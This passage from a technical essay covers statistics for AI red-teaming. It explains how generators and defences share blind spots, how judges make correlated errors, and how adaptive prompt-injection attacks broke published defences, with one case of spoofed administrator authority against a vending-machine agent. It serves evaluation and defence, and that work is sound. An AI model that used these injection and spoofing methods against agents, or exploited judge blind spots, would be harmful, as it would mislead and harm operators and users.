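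They prove that *s*/*n* is the most likely value under a model in which every defect seen once comes from an endless supply of rare ones. They also show that, if the reports are independent, *s*/*n* is on average at least as high as the true chance, but it can be too low in any single sample. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, *s*/*n* averaged 29.3% and the true chance averaged 27.7%, but *s*/*n* was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of the samples. A developer who needs a reliable upper limit should therefore add a margin for sampling error, as they suggest.

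The estimate applies to the software as tested. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that a defect hidden behind another undiscovered one adds no risk, since only users who reach the first can reach the second. But fixing a well-known defect can expose others that nobody could have reported before. Training a model to resist a common attack may likewise lead the attacker to try other attacks, so the developer needs a new sample after the fix.

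The method also requires a count of how often each defect occurred. A public bug list usually has one entry per defect, however many people encountered it, so every defect would look rare. A red-teaming log that keeps only one example of each weakness has the same problem.

### Extending the discovery curve

The Good–Turing estimate is most useful for the next few attempts. Forecasting a search ten or a hundred times longer requires an assumption about the shape of the curve. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) considers two possible shapes for the ordinary mistakes of language models, such as errors in mathematics or code. One follows Heaps' law, which describes how new words appear in a growing text. Under this law, the number of kinds of failure grows as a power of the number of failures, typically with an exponent between 0.4 and 0.6. At an exponent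 of 0.5, finding twice as many kinds takes four times as many failures.

Arbuzov and colleagues instead propose a logarithmic limit,

number of kinds ≤ *A* + *σ* ln *T*,

where *T* is the number of failures observed and *A* and *σ* are constants. If the true curve stays close to this limit, each additional kind multiplies the number of failures needed. With their cautious value of 1.85 for *σ*, finding five more kinds takes about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many.

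They present this as an assumption, not a theorem. They estimated *σ* from the sizes of published error lists, not from discovery curves. They say the test still to be done is to take samples of different sizes within one fixed use of a model, so the 1.85 figure is not reliable for jailbreaks.

### How the definition of a kind changes the estimate

All these estimates depend on where the tester draws the line between one kind of weakness and another. The 60 successes in the invented log can give very different answers:

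| Successes of each kind | Kinds seen | Chance of a new kind | Chao's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 12, 6, 2 | 4 | 0% | 4 |
| 40, 12, 6, 1, 1 | 5 | 0.1% | 6 |
| 40, 12, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 0.2% | 13 |

In the first row, the tester treats the two rarest attacks as exploiting the same weakness. In the last row, the tester splits the third kind into three. The target and the attacks are the same in every row, but the first tester would conclude that the search was complete, while the last would expect to have missed about half of the weaknesses.

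Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show the same effect in *Blind-Spot Mass*, using data from wearable motion sensors. They define blind-spot mass as the total probability of situations for which a dataset has fewer than *τ* examples. When *τ* is 1, this is the unseen probability that the Good–Turing formula estimates. They first classified the data by activity, such as walking, which gave 14 kinds of situation. Adding sensor tilt gave 44, and also adding movement intensity gave 78. The blind-spot mass rose with each refinement, although the data stayed the same.

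With fine enough categories, about 95% of the probability lay in situations with fewer than five examples, both for motion sensors and for a set of 275 hospital admissions. Pal and colleagues take the similarity as evidence of a general problem in machine learning. It may also reflect how finely they divided the data, since almost any dataset looks sparse if the categories are narrow enough. The theory assumes independent samples and accounts for situations that never appeared, but the published results give those situations a probability of zero because they use each situation's observed frequency as its probability.

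A tester can't remove this dependence, but can choose the categories before the search and calculate the estimates at two levels of detail. For a developer, a sensible category is a group of attacks that one fix would stop. If the two estimates differ greatly, the data aren't enough to determine how many fixes remain.

### When the attacker learns or repeats itself

The Good–Turing formula assumes that the next attempt will resemble the earlier ones. An attacker that has settled on one attack can therefore make the estimate fall without exploring further. Suppose it finds five kinds of weakness in its first 100 attempts, two of them only once, so the estimated chance that the next attempt finds a new kind is 2%. It then repeats its best attack 1,900 times. The two rare kinds have still appeared once each, but *n* is now 2,000, so the estimate has fallen to 0.1%. This may be a good forecast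 of what the attacker will find if it continues the same way, but the target has as many undiscovered weaknesses as before.

The estimate can also be too low if the attacker starts trying new methods. An attacker rewarded for novelty may abandon its old methods after 2,000 attempts, and its next attempt is then much more likely to find something new than you would expect from its earlier attempts.

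Böhme sketches corrections for adaptive fuzzers, and the STADS framework includes a second model in which one sample can contain several species. A red-teamer can use this model by treating each complete run of the attacker as one sample. The attacker can adapt freely within a run, but every run must start from the same state, and no information can pass between runs. If three kinds of weakness each appear in only one of ten runs, the next run should reveal about 3/10 of a new kind.

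This repair requires many full searches, because a search that used to count as thousands of attempts now counts as one sample, and ten samples give only a rough estimate. It also predicts only what more runs of the same length would find, not what longer runs would find. In Bhatt and colleagues' experiment, for example, most of the 100 parallel agents added no new type of attack. Further copies would probably have added little, but a better agent might have found something new.

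The tester can also search adaptively first, then freeze the attacker and draw independent attempts from it for the estimate. The independence assumption then holds, but the estimate applies to a weaker attacker, because the frozen attacker no longer learns from the target's replies.

### Attacks that the generator cannot produce

If an attacker never produces a certain kind of attack, that kind has zero probability in every attempt. It can't appear even once, so it adds nothing to the Good–Turing estimate or Chao's bound, however many attempts are made. Böhme therefore defines a fuzzer's effectiveness as the number of species within its own search space.

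AdvGame's attacker, for example, generated only readable text. With enough attempts, its estimated chance of finding a new kind of attack would have approached zero, even though the defended Qwen model was still vulnerable to GCG's gibberish strings.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas recommend drawing samples from real users, which avoids relying on one program's tendencies. This works well for accidental failures, since next month's users will probably behave much like this month's, but less well for attacks. An attack absent from millions of conversations can become common within days once somebody publishes the method.

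## How attacker and defence come to share blind spots

A shared blind spot is a kind of attack that the attacker does not produce and the defence has not learned to resist. Such blind spots can arise because developers often build the attacker and the defence from the same models, data, scenarios and rules, and then train the defence on the attacker's output. The target may therefore be weakest against the attacks that the attacker never produces, and no estimate made from the attacker's log can include them.

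### Measured rate and real risk

Suppose attacks come in several kinds. For each kind *i*, let *vᵢ* be the target's vulnerability, meaning the chance that one attack of that kind succeeds. Let *rᵢ* be that kind's share of the generator's attempts, and *wᵢ* its share of real attackers' attempts. Then

measured rate = Σ *rᵢvᵢ*,

real risk = Σ *wᵢvᵢ*,

real risk − measured rate = Σ (*wᵢ* − *rᵢ*)*vᵢ*.

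The difference is zero if the generator divides its attempts among the kinds of attack in the same proportions as real attackers. It is also zero if the target is equally vulnerable to every kind, since the proportions then don't matter.

In this invented example, the developer trains the target on the generator's attacks:

| Kind of attack | Generator's attempts | Real attackers' attempts | Vulnerability before training | Vulnerability after training |
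|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 25% | 40% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 25% | 40% | 1% |
| C | 20% | 25% | 40% | 1% |
| D | 0% | 25% | 40% | 40% |

Before training, the measured rate and the real risk are both 40%, even though the generator never writes an attack of kind D. After training, the measured rate is 1%, but the real risk is 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 40%, or about 11%. The measured rate has fallen fortyfold, while the real risk has fallen less than fourfold, and an attacker who uses only kind D succeeds as often as before.

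The training made the test misleading. At first, the generator's neglect of kind D attacks was unrelated to the target's vulnerability to them. Training then made the target less vulnerable only to the kinds of attack the generator covered, so the neglected kind became the most dangerous. A developer who compared the generator with human testers before training and found matching success rates would have had no warning of this.

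Real attackers may also adapt. If they notice that only kind D still works and use it for 70% of their attempts, the real risk rises to 28% with no change in the target. An attacker who tries each kind once would succeed at least once 87% of the time before training and 42% of the time afterwards.

Even a little variety in the generator would help. If 1% of its attempts were of kind D, the measured rate after training would still be only about 1.4%, but a run of 1,000 attempts would contain about 14 successes, roughly four of them from kind D. A tester who read those successes would probably notice the weakness and could train the target against it.

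Learning to resist the other three kinds of attack might also make the target less vulnerable to kind D. If it halved that vulnerability, the real risk would be about 6%. A generator that never produces kind D can't show whether this has happened. Pal and colleagues similarly split a classifier's accuracy into its accuracy in situations with enough training examples and its accuracy in the rest. If a test rarely includes situations from the second group, the overall score can be high even when the score for that group is poor.

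### Flaws that training hides

Training a defence on one attack generator's output is the most direct way for the two to share blind spots. Researchers found this problem first in image classifiers and later in language models.

An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels very slightly. The method that needs the least computation takes a single step along the gradient, the direction of change that increases the classifier's error fastest. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2018), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues studied classifiers that had trained on images from this one-step attack. The classifiers became good at resisting it, but partly because training had inadvertently curved their error surface so sharply near each image that the gradient no longer pointed towards a harmful change. Harmful changes still existed, and an attacker could find them by taking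 a small random step before calculating the gradient, or by preparing the attack on a different classifier and using the resulting images on the original.

This effect is called gradient masking. Training rewards the classifier for defeating the attack, which it can do equally well by removing the flaw or by making its gradients misleading to the attacker. To remedy this, Tramèr and colleagues also trained the classifier on images altered to fool other classifiers with fixed weights. The classifier in training couldn't influence those classifiers' gradients, so it had to resist the altered images themselves.

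Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), examined nine recently published defences and found that seven relied on gradients that misled the attacker. They designed attacks that avoided these gradients, which broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. They also listed signs that a defence's gradients may be misleading, such as when attacks copied from another model work better than attacks calculated on the target itself, or when random search finds successes that the gradient method misses. Neither should happen if the gradient method works properly, because it uses more information about the target.

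Most attackers that write prompts don't use gradients, so language models don't need to hide flaws in this particular way, but the incentive is the same. If a generator's attacks share a superficial feature, such as a turn of phrase or a typical layout, the target can earn its reward by learning to spot that feature. The defender that Liu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of attacks behaved as if it had done something like this. It resisted nearly all of those attacks, but a large share of the attacks in WildJailbreak still succeeded.

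A developer can reduce the overlap between the attacker's blind spots and the defence's by training on attacks from several unrelated sources and keeping at least one source out of training. The overlap grows when a developer keeps training against successive versions of one attacker, as OpenAI has done with GPT-Red and its predecessors.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Even an attacker that has had no contact with the target may share its blind spots. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. This method works best if the programs fail independently, because two of them will then rarely fail on the same input.

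Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing the work with one another. The programs were very reliable. In a million random tests, six never failed and the worst failed less than 1% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the failures were independent. In two tests, eight programs failed together.

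About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations. Some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody, and ordinary testing may remove the unusual faults while leaving the common ones. If the second explanation also holds for red-teaming, then after each round of finding and fixing, a larger share of the remaining weaknesses will be ones that every tester misses.

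Language models have more in common than those students did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that models gave to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

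A shared base model accounts for some of this. On the larger leaderboard, sharing an architecture raised the rate of matching errors by about 8 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by about 7. But the rate was also higher for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

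Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend after correcting for chance. The correction is necessary because two accurate models agree often just by being right. If *c* is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and *e* is the share expected from two independent models with the same accuracies, a simple corrected measure is

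(*c* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, which is *e*. If they actually do so on 91%, the measure is 0.5, halfway between independence and complete overlap. The researchers' own version also accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly. They compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend. Training on similar data is an obvious possible cause, but neither study isolates its effect.

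These are exam questions, whereas an attacker and a target do different jobs, so leaderboard scores can't show how many attacks a generator will fail to think of. Still, if two models know little about an obscure file format or minority language, the attacker is less likely to use it to hide an attack, and the target is less likely to recognise an attack hidden in it.

Models that share weights provide more direct evidence. When Liu and colleagues used one model as both attacker and defender, the attacker sometimes refused to write an attack. They regard this as a useful safety feature, since it makes the trained model harder to misuse. But it is a drawback for testing, because the target's own refusals limit which requests the test covers. Using separate weights would reduce the problem but require more computation.

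Choosing an attacker from another model family is the natural remedy for a shared base model, but it may achieve less than one would hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether the same factual claims were true, and counted how often both accepted a false one. If the models' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, both are wrong with probability

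*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% would both accept a false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors were independent, and 5% of the time if the weaker model also made every mistake the better one made.

The researchers tested 15 open models from five families, reading their judgements from their internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the correlation also fell, but the rate of shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is consistent with the formula, since a less similar model can also be less accurate. The rate of shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

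To avoid shared training data, a tester probably has to use something other than a language model trained on the usual text. This could be people, attacks collected from real incidents after the models' training ended, or a search like GCG, which tries strings that nobody would have written. Changing only the architecture may not be enough, according to a preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues.

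### Scenarios, judges and policies in common

Even unrelated models will have the same gaps if the developer puts them in the same test. Whoever builds the scenarios decides which places an attacker can reach and which goals it can have. For GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues let the attacker change one tool result or a few ordinary files, but not privileged files, such as the one where a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent. They also rejected jailbreaks that didn't look like plausible conversations.

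These limits are sensible for the attacker the researchers had in mind, and they keep the attacker from cheating. But they also set *r* to zero for anything outside them. An attack split between two tool results, each of which looks harmless alone, can't appear in such a test or in the training data it produces. The researchers say that GPT-Red has been trained less on images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks, so its coverage is uneven even within the limits.

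To see how far the training carried over, the developer kept one dataset from each area, and all agentic coding tasks, out of GPT-5.6's training. The model succeeded in more than half the cases in every held-out group, and in 89% in the best one. This is good evidence that it learned more than the details of particular tasks. However, the held-out scenarios came from the same team, with the same idea of what an attacker can do. A better check would be to have outsiders write scenarios from reports of real attacks without seeing the developer's list. The developer could also relax one limit at a time and see whether the success rate jumps.

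When the same judge is used to train the attacker, train the target and score the final test, a weakness can go undetected at all three stages. Suppose the judge regularly mistakes some kind of harmful reply for a safe one. The attacker gets no reward for eliciting such replies, so training steers it towards other attacks. The target isn't penalised for giving them, and any that occur in the final test count as successes for the defence.

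Judges also tend to favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers from 39 others without an answer key, and the scores rose with the similarity between judge and model, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this came from better models being more similar to the judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after allowing for accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' account, a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer, so it overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer. Both studies are about judging whether answers are correct, not whether they are harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes earlier work on safety judges, which found that their confidence became a worse guide to their accuracy on jailbreaks and on replies from unfamiliar models.

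Adding judges doesn't get rid of errors that they share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *φ*, they carry about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2. An unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, when independent judges would all be wrong on less than one. The best single judge did as well as the whole panel.

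A different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automated judge, and found that the two kinds made correlated errors too. The paper lists several possible reasons, including unwritten conventions in the marking rules and disagreement among the human raters, but its data can't distinguish between them.

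The surest remedies are still to check the target's actions and to have people read some of the replies that the judge passed as safe. Gorbett and colleagues suggest an easier check that needs no labels, which is to ask two models about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, both must be wrong about one of the claims. A tester could likewise ask two judges whether a reply is harmful and, separately, whether it is harmless. This catches only contradictions, so it misses a harmful reply that both judges consistently call harmless.

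The written policy is the hardest thing for a developer to vary, because it defines what counts as a failure. GPT-Red's jailbreak rewards, for example, measure harm against a particular policy violation, so a reply that causes harm the policy doesn't cover may score low, however dangerous it is. The target model is also unlikely to have learned to avoid such replies.

The 1980s specification for the anti-missile program provides some evidence on how much a shared text matters. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave it to AI coding agents that used different models and three programming languages, then tested the 48 programs that passed an entrance check. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The researchers trace many of these joint failures to hard or ambiguous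 parts of the specification. But Knight and Leveson thought ambiguity caused none of the shared faults in their own experiment, because they had corrected the document after an earlier study. They may both be right, since a passage can seem clear to the people who wrote it and still lead many readers to misread it in the same way.

Developers need a policy, but they can ask people who haven't read it to describe harms that worry them, then check which of these the policy covers. Complaints and incident reports serve the same purpose, since they start from what happened to somebody.

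Ron and colleagues also found that imperfect diversity helps. Having three programs vote cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. An extra attacker or judge that is only partly independent can still catch a good deal, but it would be a mistake to calculate the remaining risk as though it were fully independent.

### Why a second attacker may not reveal the problem

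A developer who suspects that an attacker misses some attacks might run a second attacker and compare their findings. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, using a method called capture–recapture. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose one attacker finds 20 weaknesses and another finds 15, with 12 in common. The first attacker found 12 of the second's 15, or 80%. If the second attacker's findings are a fair sample of all the weaknesses, the first attacker has found about 80% of them, so the total is 20 / 0.8 = 25. In general, the estimate is

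(number found by one × number found by the other) / number found by both.

Together the attackers found 23 different weaknesses, so the developer would conclude that only about two remain.

But there could just as well be 60 weaknesses. Suppose both attackers can find 25 of them and neither can find the other 35. If the attackers independently find 80% and 60% of the 25, they will find 20 and 15, with 12 in common on average. These are the same numbers as before, so the results can't distinguish a target with 25 weaknesses from one with 60. The estimate is correct for the weaknesses that the attackers can find, but it leaves out the rest.

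The division needn't be so sharp. The formula for shared errors also gives the expected overlap if some weaknesses are merely harder for both attackers. With 60 weaknesses, of which one attacker finds a third and the other a quarter, the results would be:

| Correlation between the attackers' findings | Expected number in common | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 60 |
| 0.26 | 8.2 | 37 |
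| 0.36 | 9.4 | 32 |
| 0.57 | 12.0 | 25 |

Gorbett and colleagues measured the middle two correlations, one for models from different families and one for models from the same family. The models were judging factual claims, so the correlations may not apply to attackers. If they did, a developer who used an attacker from another family would still underestimate the number of weaknesses by more than a third.

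A large overlap is therefore only weak evidence that the search is nearly complete, but a small one is much stronger evidence that many weaknesses remain unfound. If the two attackers had only three weaknesses in common, the estimate would be 100, and the true number would be higher still if they tended to find the same things. However, the overlap can be too small if testers record the same weakness under two names, or if the second attacker saw the first one's results and avoided them.

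Adding a third and fourth attacker can reveal some kinds of dependence, because the overlaps between their findings will differ from those expected of independent samples. It doesn't solve the main problem, because a weakness that every attacker misses doesn't appear in any of the overlaps.

### When a related attacker finds more

There is a serious argument for using an attacker from the target's own model family. Such an attacker may be better at generating text that persuades the target, because similar text would persuade the attacker too. It may also imitate the target more convincingly.

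GPT-Red's trick of imitating the target's reasoning fits this argument. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of the attacks in a test of this kind, while GPT-5.6, which trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, which probably helped it imitate how OpenAI's models reason. But Wallace and colleagues report that the trick works on a wide range of models and that another research group discovered it at about the same time, so similarity to the target may not have been essential.

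The discovery also shows that an attacker can move beyond the attacks it tries at first, since the trick appeared only later in training, after cruder ones. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, self-play also produced attacks that were 21.8% more varied in meaning, on one measure, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed target. In the four-kind example, the pressure from self-play could eventually lead the generator to write attacks of kind D, but only if the generator sometimes writes one by chance, the scenario permits it and the judge recognises the success.

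GPT-Red has also succeeded well outside its training scenarios. The researchers set it against an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and takes messages from customers. They gave it a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and to cancel another customer's order. It used false data to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. The setting was new, but a false claim of authority is a familiar kind of attack.

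Other evidence favours pairing a target with an unrelated attacker. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that the strong models improved more when the two had made different mistakes. The effect was weaker but still present after they accounted for the gap in accuracy. If training on attacks works like training on labels, which nobody has shown, a target would learn more from an attacker that is unlike it.

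To find out which effect is larger, a developer could take two model families and build an attacker and a target from each. Testing every combination with the same budget might give these invented success rates:

| | Target from family 1 | Target from family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker from family 1 | 60% | 45% |
| Attacker from family 2 | 40% | 50% |

On average, the attackers succeed 55% of the time against their own family and 42.5% against the other. Both attackers and both targets count equally in each average, so the 12.5-percentage-point difference doesn't come from one attacker being stronger or one target weaker. It would be evidence that family knowledge helps. The developer should also list the weaknesses that only the unrelated attacker found, because a related attacker can succeed more often and still miss whole kinds of attack.

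The developer would then train each target on attacks from its own family's attacker and repeat the test with both attackers. If the two success rates fall by similar proportions, the training has probably removed weaknesses in general. If the related attacker's rate falls sharply while the unrelated attacker's barely changes, the target has mainly learned to resist one attacker. In the four-kind example, the generator's rate falls from 40% to 1%, but the rate for an attacker that used all four kinds equally would fall only to 11%. The rate for an unrelated attacker that never used kind D would also fall to 1%, so similar falls are evidence of general improvement only to the extent that the two attackers miss different kinds of attack.

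## Testing the defence with attackers it was not trained on

A target trained on one generator's attacks should do well against more attacks from that generator, so a useful test has to include a kind of attack that was left out of training. The choice of what to leave out determines which weaknesses the test can find.

### What a developer can hold out

The simplest option is to hold out individual attacks. The developer splits the generator's output at random, trains the target on one part and tests it on the other. This exposes a target that has only memorised particular wordings. But generators produce near-copies of the same attack, which usually end up on both sides of the split. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger set of attacks may contain one attack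 repeated many times.

A developer can also hold out scenarios, for example by testing a target on injections in hotel bookings after training it to resist them in meeting invitations. Holding out a whole domain, such as every coding task, is a harder test because the tools and the natural ways to disguise an attack also change.

A developer holds out an attack method by grouping attacks by how they work and keeping all examples of each method on the same side of the train-test split. AdvGame in effect held out gibberish attacks, because its attacker never wrote gibberish during training. GCG, which produces gibberish strings, was then more effective against the defended Qwen model than any other attack.

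Finally, the developer can test the defence with a new attacker, either people or a model with a different origin. The other designs all require the developer to know what to leave out of training. A new attacker may use a method nobody has listed, although it may also miss some of the same attacks as the old one.

### Stored attacks and adaptive attackers

Each of these designs can use static or adaptive attacks. A static attack is one that somebody wrote before the test and that stays the same whatever the target does. An adaptive attacker studies the finished target and changes its attacks to suit. The combinations differ in what they can find:

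| Held out | Replaying stored attacks can reveal | A fresh adaptive search can reveal | Neither can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual attacks | Memorised wordings | New variations that get past the defence | Failures in other tasks, or against attacks the generator never writes |
| Scenarios | Resistance tied to particular tasks | Openings that the new tasks give the same attacker | Failures in other domains, or against attacks the generator never writes |
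| Domains | Resistance that doesn't carry over, say from email to coding | Weaknesses peculiar to the new kind of work | Failures against attacks the generator never writes |
| Attack method | Weakness to a known method missing from training | Weakness to that method after somebody tunes it to this defence | Weakness to methods nobody has listed |
| Attacker | Weakness to what others found against older targets | Weaknesses that the developer and its generator both overlooked | Blind spots that the new attacker shares |

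Stored attacks take few resources to rerun and make it easy to compare versions, and a defence that fails against one has a real weakness. But they can't exploit weaknesses that the defence introduced, because their writers had never seen it. An adaptive search can exploit those weaknesses, although its result depends on the attacker's skill and budget. The designs in the table can also be combined. For example, an attacker might adapt to a model on some tasks, then freeze the attacks and try them on others.

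### What happens when somebody rewrites the attacks

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested existing and new attacks on an agent based on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This was then one of the models most resistant to hijacking on the AgentDojo benchmark, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for the model using a random selection of tasks from AgentDojo's simulated office. On office tasks they had not used to develop the attacks, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

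Both tests used the same model, so the 11% had mostly measured how old the attacks were. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and messaging environments, even though they weren't written for them. A real attacker might therefore succeed without knowing much about the victim's system.

CAISI also repeated its attacks 25 times for each of five attack goals. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. This average combines goals as different as sending a harmless email and running a malicious program. CAISI recommends reporting each goal separately because a rare success at the most harmful one may matter most.

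In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues did the same to 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. They chose an attack for each defence from four families: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, the language-model search described earlier, and people. These were the results of the automated attacks:

| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
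|---|---|---|
| Added instructions (3 defences) | Marks the trusted text, repeats the user's request, or adds an optimised warning | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on attacks (3) | Trains the model to resist prepared attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (4) | Has a separate classifier look for attacks | 71% for PIGuard, 90% or more for the others |
| Hidden checks (2) | Runs a secret test to see whether the input has changed the model's behaviour | 95% for MELON; more than 80% accuracy on the attacker's task for Data Sentinel |

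The defences most relevant here rely on training with attacks that their developers prepared in advance, partly with fixed rules. The reinforcement-learning attacker usually got past them by imitating messages from the system's operator. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Optimising new attacks during training worked for image classifiers, but it made them robust only to the kinds of attack included in the optimisation.

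Meta SecAlign, one of the three, shows how much a result can depend on the attacker. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against it, but the adaptive search succeeded in 96% of the scenarios it tried on the same benchmark.

The figures above 90% depend heavily on the model behind the defence. With GPT-5 Mini as the target, the search broke 75% of scenarios with no added defence and between 47% and 81% with one. The lowest figure was for Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text. With Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search broke 99% of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues expect that a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, but they didn't test this, and they ran each search only once per scenario. Some of these defences may therefore make attacks on a strong model harder to find, even if they don't stop them.

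### What public competitions add

A competition brings in hundreds of attackers whom the developer didn't train and who adapt to the target. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one that the security company Gray Swan ran over three weeks in late 2025 with several AI developers and government institutes. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, in scenarios where an agent used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the reply to the user. Participants saw the agent's response to each attempt, then decided whether to submit the attack for judging.

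The participants broke every model. Their success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results look much worse when counted by scenario, with Claude Opus 4.5 broken in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that the participants were running out of working attacks.

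Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. How often an attack worked depended heavily on which model it had first succeeded against. Attacks that had first succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had first succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

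The difficulty of a set of stored attacks is therefore limited by the robustness of the models they were developed against. Most of the attacks in this set were developed against the less robust models, and Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 97.5% of them. However, people had broken it in more than a third of the live scenarios. A developer who had only the replay results would have overestimated the model's robustness.

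The results also support holding out whole domains. Only one strategy was among the three most successful for more than one of the three kinds of agent. But some attacks worked across many settings. One family of nearly identical attacks, which present the situation as a simulation with its own controls, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

That family came from a single participant, as did three of the four other families the researchers identified. A competition with hundreds of entrants can therefore miss a whole method if the one person who would have thought of it doesn't take part.

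Success rates from different competitions are hard to compare. An earlier Gray Swan contest, in March and April 2025, produced 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, according to Gray Swan (2025). That rate of 3.4% is close to the later contest's overall rate of 3.2%, but probably by coincidence, since the models, the goals and the standard of success had all changed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the paper on the earlier contest, turned that contest's attacks into a benchmark. The success rate on it was close to 100% for every agent tested, so stored attacks can be a severe test while they are new.

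Gray Swan's most recent contest, with $300,000 in prizes, was due to release new scenarios each week until November 2, 2026. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, says in Kahn (2026), *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. If he is right, a fall in human success rates could be partly due to a change in who takes part. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* still recommends such contests, especially for models that already resist the known static attacks.

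### How OpenAI tested GPT-5.6

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 in several of the ways in the grid. Wallace and colleagues report these results:

| Test | Held out of training | Attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | Environments | New ones from GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |
| Strongest attacks, separate datasets, all agentic coding | Attacks, scenarios and a domain | Stored ones that had worked before | Model resisted from just over 50% to 89% |
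| Rerun of the 2025 competition's scenarios | Scenarios | New ones from GPT-Red, which could query the target | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Replay of the competition's attacks | Scenarios and attackers | Stored ones that people had written | Model resisted all of them |

GPT-Red generated attacks for GPT-5.6's training and was also the attacker in the direct-injection test and the rerun. Both tests were adaptive and used situations that were new to the model, so they are good evidence that GPT-Red can't easily get past the defences the model learned from its attacks, but they can't show whether the model resists kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't write.

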